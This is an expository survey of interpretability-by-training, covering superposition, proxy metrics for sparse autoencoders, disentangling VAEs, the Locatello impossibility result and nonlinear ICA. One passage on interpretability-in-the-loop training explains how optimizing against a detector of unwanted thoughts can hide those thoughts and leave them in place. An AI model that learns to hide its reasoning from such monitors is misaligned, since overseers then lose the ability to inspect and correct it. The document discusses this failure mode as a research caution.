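# Can training objectives produce interpretable representations, or only ones that score well on interpretability metrics?

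## Interpretable representations and the scores that stand in for them

Engineers choose a neural network's architecture and training procedure, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The resulting weights come without an explanation of what they do. Interpretability research tries to work out what such networks compute and why they behave as they do. Most of its methods analyse a network after it has been trained. A smaller body of work tries to avoid that labour by training the network to have readable internals from the start.

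Training requires a number to optimize, and nobody has a formula for whether a person can understand a representation. Researchers therefore optimize something they can measure and hope that the representations become easier to understand as a result. Sometimes they do, but sometimes the number improves while the representations stay as obscure as before, which is hard to notice if you check only the number.

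### Neurons, features and superposition

As a network processes an input, each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. This list is a *representation* of the input, and the network's output depends on it. A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a 512-dimensional space, so researchers often talk about directions in that space. A *neuron* is a single coordinate of the list, in places where the architecture makes single coordinates special, usually by applying a function such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero) to each one separately.

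*Feature* is harder to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and lean towards one without committing to it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the word for a geometric structure in activation space, in practice usually a direction, that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects how the model handles it. Under this definition, a direction that correlates with French text is not the model's feature for French unless it also affects how the model handles French.

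A neuron that represents only one feature is *monosemantic*, and such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in Inception v1, an older vision model, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. These neurons are *polysemantic*, so an observer who knows only that one of them is active can't tell which of its several meanings applies.

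One explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. A small example is a representation with only two coordinates and three features, A, B and C, each either off (0) or on (1). A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so the features use three directions 120 degrees apart. When on, A adds (1, 0) to the state, B adds (−0.5, 0.87) and C adds (−0.5, −0.87). Reading a feature back means multiplying the state by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, adding up the results, and applying ReLU.

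| Features on | State | Raw readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature on, the readings are perfect, because the overlap between directions is negative and ReLU removes it. With two on, each halves the other's reading, an effect called *interference*. With all three on, the state is the same as if nothing were on. So the scheme works well only if the features are sparse, meaning rarely on. If each is on 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 5% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one, compared with 57% if each is on half the time.

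Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on this kind of problem and found this dependence. When features were dense, the networks represented only the most important ones, one per dimension. As features became sparser, the networks represented more of them, arranged in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. In the earlier example, the first coordinate changes with all three features and the second with both B and C, so neither coordinate means much on its own.

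How far this describes real language models is less settled. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that they show strong superposition and fit the quantitative predictions of a toy model. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues found this when they tried to train superposition out of a model by forcing its activations to be sparse, in the extreme case allowing only one active neuron at a time. Superposition disappeared, but the neurons stayed polysemantic.

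They explain this by comparing losses. Suppose four kinds of context are equally common, each calls for a different next word, and the model has a single neuron that either fires or does not. If the neuron fires for only one context, the model gets that context right and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training minimises loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. (This argument applies to the usual loss for language models; under a squared-error loss the two solutions can tie.) The model fully satisfied the training constraint without developing the single-meaning neurons that researchers wanted.

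### Proxy metrics

Sparsity in that experiment was a *proxy metric*, a measurable score that stands in for interpretability. Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for a single number that would show whether their method was working, but found none satisfactory. Their most principled candidate, based on total information, did not generally track how interpretable the features looked to them, so they relied on a mixture of measurements and reading examples by hand. Reading by hand works for research but can't serve as a loss, because training has to evaluate its objective at every step and compute which small change in the weights would improve it.

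The usual proxies are these:

- Independence of coordinates. If the coordinates vary independently, perhaps each tracks one *factor of variation*, a property that generated the data, such as an object's position or colour.
- Sparsity, either few active units per input or few connections between units.
- Agreement with labels. A unit named "has wings" should be active on the pictures that people labelled that way.
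- Circuit size. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts and connections that accounts for some behaviour, and a smaller one is easier to follow.
- A judge's rating. One language model reads passages on which a unit is active and writes a description of the unit; a judge, also a language model, uses the description to predict where the unit is active in other passages. The accuracy of the predictions is the score.

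All of them are reasonable bets, but they all have loopholes. Some loopholes are easy to see, such as one in sparse autoencoders, though most are harder to spot. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, training would penalize each entry it uses, but a count of entries has no useful gradient, so the standard penalty is on the total size of the entries' coefficients. As Barez and colleagues explain, the autoencoder could then shrink every coefficient and lengthen the dictionary's vectors to compensate, which would lower the penalty without changing the output or making anything sparser. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of the vectors.

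### Identifiability and inductive bias

Even without a loophole, several quite different solutions might score well. A set of hidden factors is *identifiable* when the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling the units. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give an example where the factors are not identifiable. If the sentiment and topic of a text always change together in the data, a method will not recover them separately, however much data it gets.

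When several solutions fit the data, training still arrives at one of them, and anything in the model, the training or the data that influences which one is an *inductive bias*. A theorem shows that disentangling autoencoders need some such bias. Its effect can be very large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known, equally frequent features. TopK, which caps the number of active entries on each input, recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, which applies the same cap only on average over a batch of inputs, recovered 3 of the 3,200, though it still accounted for about two thirds of the variance in the data. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's stricter cap, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

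### Five tests of interpretability

An *independent check* is a test of interpretability that the training objective did not reward. Five such checks recur, and each misses different problems.

The most direct test is to compare the learned units with the true factors, where those are known. Korznikov and colleagues also ran a more realistic version of their experiment, in which some features were far more common than others. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all from the most frequent ones. This test can't be run on a language model, because nobody knows its true features. Artificial data of this sort also assumes the superposition hypothesis, so even a perfect result would leave open whether real activations have that structure.

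Another option is to train again from a different random seed and see whether the same units come back. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of units came back in one large autoencoder for the language model Llama 3 8B. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, who want consistency across runs to become a standard requirement, report 0.80 on a correlation measure for TopK autoencoders. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the small model GPT-2 and found that a feature from one run reappeared in another about 75% of the time. These three figures do not really conflict, because they come from different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

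Failing the seed test is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the GPT-2 experiment, most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features each contributed little, but together they spanned a region of activation space that did recur, so different runs may have divided the same region into different features. Passing the test can also mislead. Every run uses the same data and objective, so a mistake that the objective encourages should appear in every run.

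Interventions test more directly how the model uses a unit. If a unit means "Arabic script", switching it off should hurt the model's predictions of Arabic characters and little else. Bricken and colleagues found this for one of their learned features. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the places where the feature was active, and removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. Their autoencoder had no information about effects on the output during training, so removing the feature was a fully independent check.

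Interventions can still mislead researchers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a tiny network with three units. The first tracks the input but feeds into nothing, the second feeds the output but never varies, and the third carries the input to the output. Overwriting the first two along their shared direction activates the second and changes the output exactly as overwriting the third would. An experimenter would conclude that the network represents the concept along that direction, which it never uses. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove a more general result about *causal abstraction*, the practice of matching a network's internal states to the steps of a simpler algorithm. If the matching function can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm.

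The last of the three bears most directly on training objectives. Some methods learn which part of a state to overwrite, and on one benchmark overwriting the learned part typically changed the output two to three times as much as overwriting the whole state, even though the whole contains the part. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. So if the whole state moves the answer by 1 and the learned part moves it by 3, the remainder must move it by about −2. The large effect therefore doesn't show how cleanly the part isolates a concept, and an intervention test loses much of its value once training has rewarded the size of the effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that it aimed at the network's own effect instead of rewarding a bigger one, most of the excess disappeared.

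Each unit in a set can also be clear while the set leaves out most of what the model uses. Coverage tests check for this, usually by replacing the model's activations with a version rebuilt from the interpretable units and measuring how much worse the model predicts. An exact copy of the activations would get a perfect score and explain nothing, so coverage needs to be paired with another test. Averages over units are risky here too, because a few units account for much of the activation, and an explanation of the model will rely on those most. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found some whose typical unit looked monosemantic while the units with the largest share of the activation were harder to interpret and more redundant.

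Finally, a *null baseline* repeats the analysis on a version with random or untrained parts to see whether the score drops. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got significant brain activity from a standard analysis. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for sparse autoencoders trained on language models with randomised weights. In many settings, the judge's ratings were close to those for trained models. Korznikov and colleagues instead randomised the autoencoder, holding some of its components at or near random values. The judge rated it 0.87, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. On a test of targeted editing, it scored 0.73 and the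 fully trained one scored 0.72.

These results are stronger evidence against the scores than against the units. A partly frozen autoencoder still trains its other components, and the mildest frozen version let each dictionary vector turn by up to 37 degrees, enough for real learning. Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the ratings had missed. Units from the randomised models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens (words or pieces of words) at every depth, while units from the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. So if units score little better than the baseline, the score may just be too coarse to detect a difference. Even a clear improvement over the baseline shows only that training made some difference, not that a unit's label is right.

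### Designing for study and rewarding a score

"Training a model to be interpretable" can mean two rather different things. One is building the model so that it is easier to study. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They count a design as intrinsically interpretable only if its interpretable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. A network that must keep most of its weights at zero is an example. Its loss does not measure whether anybody understands the result, so researchers find that out after training.

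The other activity is to feed an interpretability tool's output into the loss or the reward. The online essay *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* gives this practice its name and concedes that the practice deserves its bad reputation. It quotes the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Yudkowsky was referring to a detector of unwanted thoughts. Training can satisfy the detector by removing those thoughts or by making them harder to detect. Rewarding a high interpretability score can fail in a similar way, because training can raise the score by making the units clearer or by exploiting whatever the score overlooks. This is an instance of Goodhart's law.

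Many real systems fall in between. A sparsity penalty, for example, is both a design choice and a rewarded score. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Guide Labs built its language model Steerling-8B by making interpretability a constraint that training optimises alongside the language-modelling objective. For such systems, which quantities went into the loss matters more than which category the system is put in. A judge's rating is an independent check on a network if training rewarded only sparse weights, but if training rewarded that judge's rating, the rating mostly measures how well the training worked.

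## Disentangling autoencoders: an impossibility theorem and a test on 12,000 models

In the late 2010s many researchers tried to get readable units by training models to make their coordinates independent. They worked mostly with simple artificial pictures. In the data set dSprites, a program draws each picture, a white shape on a black background, from five factors of variation: shape, scale, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. A *disentangled representation* of these pictures would have one coordinate per factor, so that sliding the shape sideways changes only one number. Researchers wanted to learn such coordinates from unlabeled pictures. Because a program drew the pictures, they could afterwards compare the learned coordinates with the true factors.

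### The variational autoencoder and its loss

An autoencoder has two halves. An encoder compresses an input x into a short list of numbers z, the code, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z. Each entry of the code is a *latent*. In a *variational* autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean μ and a noise level σ for each latent, and training draws the code at random around the mean:

z = μ + σε, where ε is fresh Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1.

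The loss for one input has two terms:

loss = reconstruction error + β × KL, where KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1), summed over the latents.

An ordinary VAE has β = 1. The reconstruction error measures how far the decoder's output is from x. It favours precise codes, because noise makes different inputs hard to tell apart. The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term measures how far the code's distribution is from a fixed reference, the *prior*, which is usually a standard Gaussian. A latent with mean 0 and noise level 1 for every input has zero KL, but it carries no information. A latent with mean 1 and noise level 0.1 is informative, but its KL is ½(1 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1), about 2.3. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, therefore describe the latents as noisy channels and the KL term as an upper bound on how much information they can transmit.

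The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, raises β above 1 and so penalizes information in the latent code more heavily. Burgess and colleagues show the effect on pictures of a blurry blob that varies only in horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the position over four latents, and in places a tiny change in the code made the blob jump. A β-VAE with β = 150 used two latents, and the blob moved smoothly. A high β usually makes reconstructions worse.

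To avoid this drawback, Burgess and colleagues proposed penalising the gap between the KL term and a target that rises during training, a method now known as AnnealedVAE. They motivated it with a model that received the true factors of dSprites and learned to divide a limited amount of information among them. At 3.1 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), its reconstructions showed only the position of the shape. Scale had appeared by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. Factors that affect many pixels came first, and the researchers hoped each new factor would get its own latent.

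### Penalising dependence between latents

A high β penalises several things at once. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that the KL term, averaged over the data, is a sum of three parts:

average KL = information about the input + total correlation + mismatch of each single latent with the prior.

*Total correlation* is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the latents and the distribution they would have if each varied on its own. It is zero exactly when the latents are independent. If the true factors are independent, it seems natural to penalise this part more and leave the information alone. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, arrived at the same idea separately. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, used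 a cheaper substitute, covariance, which detects only linear dependence. The resulting family looks like this:

| Method | Change to the ordinary VAE loss |
|---|---|
| β-VAE | Multiplies the whole KL term by β > 1 |
| AnnealedVAE | Penalises the gap between the KL term and a rising target |
| FactorVAE | Adds a penalty on total correlation, which a second network estimates |
| β-TCVAE | Adds the same penalty, with a formula that estimates it from each batch |
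| DIP-VAE-I | Pushes the means μ towards zero covariance and unit variance |
| DIP-VAE-II | Does the same to the sampled codes z |

FactorVAE estimates total correlation by shuffling each latent separately across a batch of codes, which preserves the distribution of each latent but destroys any dependence between them. A second network learns to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones. The better it can do this, the more dependent the latents are, and its average log-odds on real codes give the estimate.

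Kim and Mnih warn that low total correlation is necessary for disentangling but not sufficient. An encoder that outputs pure noise has a total correlation of zero. The reconstruction term rules out this case, since a picture can't be rebuilt from noise. But a model can have low total correlation and perfect reconstruction and still fail to disentangle.

### Theorem 1

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove the following. Let z be a list of two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the possible values of z onto themselves, with two properties:

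- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. Formally, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere.

So f(z) looks statistically just like the true factors and yet mixes them completely. The proof builds such a function in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, the share of cases that fall below it. The factors are now independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
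2. Turn each percentile into the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian. Together the factors now form a perfectly round cloud.
3. Rotate the cloud, using a rotation matrix with no zero entries. A round cloud looks the same after any rotation, so the distribution is unchanged, but each new coordinate is a mixture of all the old ones.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1, one coordinate at a time.

All the mixing happens in step 3, because the other steps treat each coordinate separately. Step 3 also supplies the infinity of functions, since there are infinitely many suitable matrices. (Locatello and colleagues construct theirs from reflections, which preserve a round cloud just as well.)

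Take two factors that are both uniform between 0 and 1, so that step 1 does nothing, and rotate by 45 degrees. Suppose the factors have the values (0.84, 0.50). The 84th percentile of a standard Gaussian is about 0.99 and the 50th is 0, so step 2 gives (0.99, 0). The rotation turns this into (0.70, 0.70), and converting back to percentiles gives (0.76, 0.76). The same calculation for four points gives:

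| True factors | New coordinates |
|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.84, 0.50) | (0.76, 0.76) |
| (0.50, 0.84) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| (0.84, 0.84) | (0.50, 0.92) |

Moving only the second factor of the point (0.84, 0.50) to 0.84 changes both new coordinates, from (0.76, 0.76) to (0.50, 0.92). Yet over the whole data set, the new coordinates are independent and uniform, like the original factors.

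Two programs could draw the same pictures from different inputs. One takes the true factors. The other takes the new coordinates, converts them back to the true factors and then draws exactly as the first one does. Both produce the same pictures equally often, so it is impossible to tell from any amount of data which program made them. A code that is disentangled for one program is entangled for the other. The total correlation is zero either way, so penalising it can't help a method choose between the two sets of coordinates.

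Researchers in nonlinear independent component analysis, a neighbouring field, had known since 1999 that independence alone does not generally identify hidden sources. Locatello and colleagues showed explicitly how to construct alternatives in which every factor is mixed with every other.

The theorem is about arbitrary data, so it does not show that disentangling must fail on any particular data set. As Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, real data may have structure that a suitable model could exploit. In the example, one of the two programs might be much easier for a network to learn, which would be an inductive bias. Disentangling succeeds only if the model favours certain solutions and those solutions are the right ones for the data. Whether existing methods meet both conditions is an empirical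 question.

### How to score disentanglement

Answering this question requires a way to score disentanglement, but researchers have never agreed on a formal definition of it. They have proposed many metrics, all of which need either the true factors of variation or many labels.

Higgins and colleagues proposed an early disentanglement metric along with the β-VAE. The test holds one factor fixed, varies the others, and records how much each latent differs between pairs of pictures. A linear classifier then predicts which factor was fixed. If the code is disentangled, the latent for that factor stays the same, which identifies the factor. Kim and Mnih found a flaw in this test. If a code leaves out one factor entirely, the classifier can learn that the missing factor was the fixed one whenever all the latents change. They show a β-VAE that scored 100% even though it represented only horizontal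 position, vertical position and scale, and ignored orientation. Their own metric gives the classifier only the index of the latent that varied least, so it can no longer identify a missing factor this way.

The *mutual information gap* (MIG) of Chen and colleagues compares the two latents that carry the most information about each factor. It subtracts the second latent's information about the factor from the first's, divides by the factor's entropy to put the result between 0 and 1, and averages over factors. The rotated coordinates in the table above would score 0, because both carry the same amount of information about each factor. The SAP score of Kumar and colleagues measures a similar gap in how well single latents predict each factor. Two more metrics, Modularity and DCI Disentanglement, measure whether each latent relates to only one factor.

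These scores can disagree badly. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, shows two models whose latents look about equally clean. The first has the higher MIG, 0.66 to 0.33, but the second has the higher DCI Disentanglement, 0.94 to 0.77. Over many models, most of the metrics are at least mildly correlated, with Modularity as the main exception. A high score on one metric is therefore decent evidence, but not proof, of the property people care about.

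### Training 12,600 models

In their 2019 study, Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, using all six methods on seven data sets with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds each. The data sets were dSprites, three harder variants of it (with coloured shapes, noisy backgrounds, or patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shape), and three sets of pictures of 3D objects. Every model had the same architecture and ten latents. They scored each model on six metrics: the two classifier tests, MIG, SAP, Modularity and DCI Disentanglement. None of the training losses used the true factors, so all six metrics were independent checks.

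The choice of method mattered less than the literature suggested. On average, the training objective explained 37% of the variance in a model's scores, and the objective and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. The ranges of scores for the different methods overlapped heavily, and in many cases a lucky run with a bad setting beat an unlucky run with a good one. The study tried only six preset strengths per method, so some methods might do better with finer tuning.

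A spread this wide would be tolerable if one could train many models and recognize the good ones without labels. Locatello and colleagues checked quantities available during training, such as the reconstruction error, the KL term and the total correlation. None of them tracked the disentanglement scores consistently, so they were not a reliable way to choose the most disentangled models.

They also tried borrowing settings from elsewhere. For each trial they picked the method and strength that scored best on some metric and data set, retrained with another seed, and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. This table gives the share of 10,000 trials in which the borrowed setting did at least as well:

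| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Chance would give about 50%. The 80.7% shows that settings matter, but reaching it requires labels for the data set one wants to disentangle, and anyone with those labels could use them in training instead. Borrowing settings barely helped when both the data set and the metric were new. The 2020 version of the study added an eighth data set, real photographs of a robotic arm, and found similar results, with 81.9% and 52.7% at the two extremes.

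People also expected disentangled codes to make later tasks learnable from fewer examples. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably show this benefit, although Locatello and colleagues note that few of their models were well disentangled.

Looking back on this work in his doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) reports that labels for 0.01–0.5% of the data, even imprecise ones, were enough to train disentangled models and to identify them. This held on seven data sets, where no choice of unsupervised penalty had done the same.

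Researchers still use this family of models and still tune it separately for each data set. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) compares a newer variant with the ordinary VAE and DIP-VAE-I. The weight on DIP-VAE-I's covariance penalty ranges from 0.1 to 10 across the paper's seven data sets, which include data on gene activity and white wine.

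### Independent samples and correlated means

The study's most instructive result for anyone designing an interpretability objective concerns what the penalty applies to. Most of the methods penalise dependence between the noisy, sampled codes that the decoder sees during training, but after training people drop the noise and use the means as the representation.

Locatello and colleagues measured the total correlation of both the sampled codes and the means. As the penalty got stronger, the total correlation of the sampled codes generally fell, as the losses were designed to make it do. But the total correlation of the means, which are what people actually use, generally rose.

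For example, suppose two latents have means that are always equal, with a variance of 0.1, and each latent adds its own noise with a variance of 0.9. The means have a correlation of 1, but the sampled codes have a variance of 1 and a correlation of only 0.1, so a penalty on dependence between the sampled codes would be close to zero. Raising β also penalizes precise codes more heavily, which encourages noisy codes that can hide correlations between the means in this way.

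The exception was DIP-VAE-I, whose penalty acts directly on the means and kept their total correlation low. DIP-VAE-II, which penalises the samples, did so only on some data sets. Penalising the right quantity can therefore fix the mismatch, but DIP-VAE-I did not produce better disentangled models. Locatello and colleagues found its scores comparable to those of the other methods, except on one added metric, where it did worse. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) likewise reports no strong correlation between the total correlation of the means and the SAP score on two data sets. The theorem would lead one to expect this, since the rotated coordinates are perfectly independent too.

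Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that low total correlation accompanied a high MIG in their β-TCVAE. But their comparison averaged the runs for each value of β, which hides differences between seeds, and it covered only two data sets. Both findings can be true, because a stronger penalty may help on average in some settings and still be a poor guide to whether a given model is disentangled.

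### Why β-VAEs sometimes succeed

β-VAEs find the true factors surprisingly often, given that independence cannot single them out. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) trace this success to a shortcut in the standard implementation.

In its ideal form, the VAE loss does not change when the code is rotated and the decoder undoes the rotation. Standard encoders, however, give each latent its own noise level, so the noise around a code can stretch along the axes but never diagonally. Engineers presumably chose this because it makes the computation easier, but it also makes the loss depend on the direction of the axes.

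In a small example from Rolínek and colleagues, a decoder turns two latents, x and y, into three outputs: 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise in x adds 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 times its variance to the squared error, while noise in y adds only 3 times its variance. The KL term limits precision by roughly fixing the product of the two variances, say at 1. The expected error is then lowest when x is precise and y is noisy, at 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5.

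If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the decoder can still produce exactly the same outputs, but the multipliers become 30.5 and 22.5. Noise in either latent now adds substantial error, so the lowest possible error is 2√(30.5 × 22.5), or about 52.4, which is much higher than with the original axes.

More generally, they prove that this part of the loss is smallest when different latents change the output in perpendicular directions. For a linear decoder, these are the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA), the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. In a nonlinear network, the same holds locally, around each data point.

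So the bias is towards directions of variance, and it leads to the true factors only where they lie along those directions. In the example they nearly do, but the effects of x and y are not quite perpendicular, and turning the axes by about another 5 degrees would lower the error slightly further, to about 23.2. If x and y were the true factors, the bias would lead to axes slightly off from them. If instead two factors had perpendicular and equally large effects, every rotation would give the same error and the bias would disappear.

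To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues trained β-VAEs that kept the KL penalty but let the noise stretch in any direction, not just along the latent axes. On dSprites, the disentanglement score dropped from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder.

This accounts for the model's half of the luck. For the data's half, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, changed the pictures instead. They trained several β-VAEs, picked the most and the least disentangled, and then trained another network to add faint patterns to the pictures. The patterns made the pictures easier to rebuild from the entangled code and harder to rebuild from the disentangled one. The factors stayed exactly as they were, and each pixel could change only by a small amount. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size. The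 average MIG over ten seeds on Shapes3D, a data set of simple rendered scenes, was as follows:

| Method | Original pictures | Faint patterns | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

A plain autoencoder scored 0.06 on the original pictures, so the faint patterns removed nearly all of the β-VAE's advantage. Changing the penalty strength mostly did not restore that advantage. The results on dSprites suggest the same thing less clearly, because random noise also lowered several scores there.

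SlowVAE and PCL, in the last two rows, both use the order of pictures in a sequence as extra information. SlowVAE comes with a proof that its factors are identifiable, but its score still collapsed, which suggests that in practice it had been relying on the same accident as the other VAEs. PCL is not a VAE and has no such noise, and the patterns made no clear difference to its score.

Zietlow and colleagues designed their patterns specifically to make VAEs fail, so the experiment shows that the VAEs' success is fragile, but not how often they would fail in ordinary use. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real photographs have the same convenient structure as Shapes3D, and they may well have it.

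## Recovering the factors with extra information: nonlinear independent component analysis

The theorem about disentangling autoencoders rules out recovering hidden factors from independence alone, but a method may have other information to use. Researchers in *independent component analysis* (ICA) have studied this possibility for decades. ICA tries to recover independent sources from observations that mix them, such as the voices of several people from several microphones that each record everyone. Its main results are identifiability theorems, which state which assumptions are needed and how much can be recovered under them.

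### Grades of identifiability

Formally, a model is a set of parameter settings θ, each of which gives a distribution P(θ) over the data. The model is identifiable if P(θ₁) = P(θ₂) implies θ₁ = θ₂, so that no two settings give the same distribution.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate identifiability with coins. The probability that a coin lands heads is identifiable because enough tosses reveal it. But if a computer draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ and prints "heads" when the number is positive, the share of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a deviation of 2 gives the same results as a mean of 2 with a deviation of 4. More data or a better algorithm can't recover μ and σ, because the model itself produces the same results for different values of them.

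The strict definition is usually too much to ask, so researchers settle for identifiability up to some class of transformations. For interpretability the class matters a great deal:

| What remains undetermined | Does one unit track one factor? | Where this happens |
|---|---|---|
| Order, sign and scale of the factors | Yes | Linear ICA with non-Gaussian sources |
| Order, and a separate function applied to each factor | Yes, on a distorted scale | Nonlinear ICA with a suitable side variable |
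| An invertible linear map | Not in general | The last layer of a language model |
| Nonlinear mixing of all the factors | No | Nonlinear ICA from independence alone |

### Linear mixtures

Linear ICA tries to recover a list of independent sources s from observations x = As, where A is an unknown invertible matrix. This fails if the sources are Gaussian, because after rescaling they form a round cloud that looks the same when rotated, so we can't tell the original sources from rotated ones.

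Other distributions don't have this symmetry. Take two fair coins, s₁ and s₂, with the values +1 and −1, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

The new coordinates are uncorrelated but far from independent, because exactly one of them is always zero, v when the coins agree and u when they differ. A method that requires independence will therefore reject this rotation. Swapping the coins, flipping their signs or rescaling them preserves independence, so the method can't determine order, sign or scale.

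Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof of the general case. If the recovered coordinates are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of functions of one coordinate each, so its mixed second derivatives are all zero. For a rotation of independent sources, this is possible only if each new coordinate contains a single source or the log-densities have constant second derivatives, which only Gaussians do. One Gaussian source does not prevent recovery, but a rotation could still mix two Gaussian sources and leave the resulting coordinates independent.

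Sums of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so in practice one can find the sources by searching for the combinations of the recordings that look least Gaussian.

### Nonlinear mixtures

If the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, assuming that the sources are non-Gaussian no longer helps recover them. A 1952 construction by Georges Darmois shows why, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised it slightly in 1999.

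In a group of children, height and weight are related. If we replace each child's weight with its percentile among children of the same height, the percentile is independent of height, because at every height it runs evenly from 0 to 100. Height and percentile together still determine weight, so no information is lost. Height now looks like an independent component, but the same procedure could make weight, height times weight, or any other observed quantity look like one too.

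The construction assumes that every data point is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. Real data often have more structure, such as an order in time, and most positive results in nonlinear ICA use it.

### The identifiable VAE

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, assume that each observation x comes with a second observed variable u. This could be the time of the recording, a class label or the previous data point. The factors z must be independent once u is given, but their distributions change with u. The resulting model, the identifiable VAE or iVAE, generates x as f(z) plus noise, where f is an unknown function that never maps two different z to the same point. The fixed prior of an ordinary VAE gives way to a conditional one:

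p(z | u) = product over factors i of [Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Zᵢ(u)] × exp( Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u) ), with j running from 1 to k

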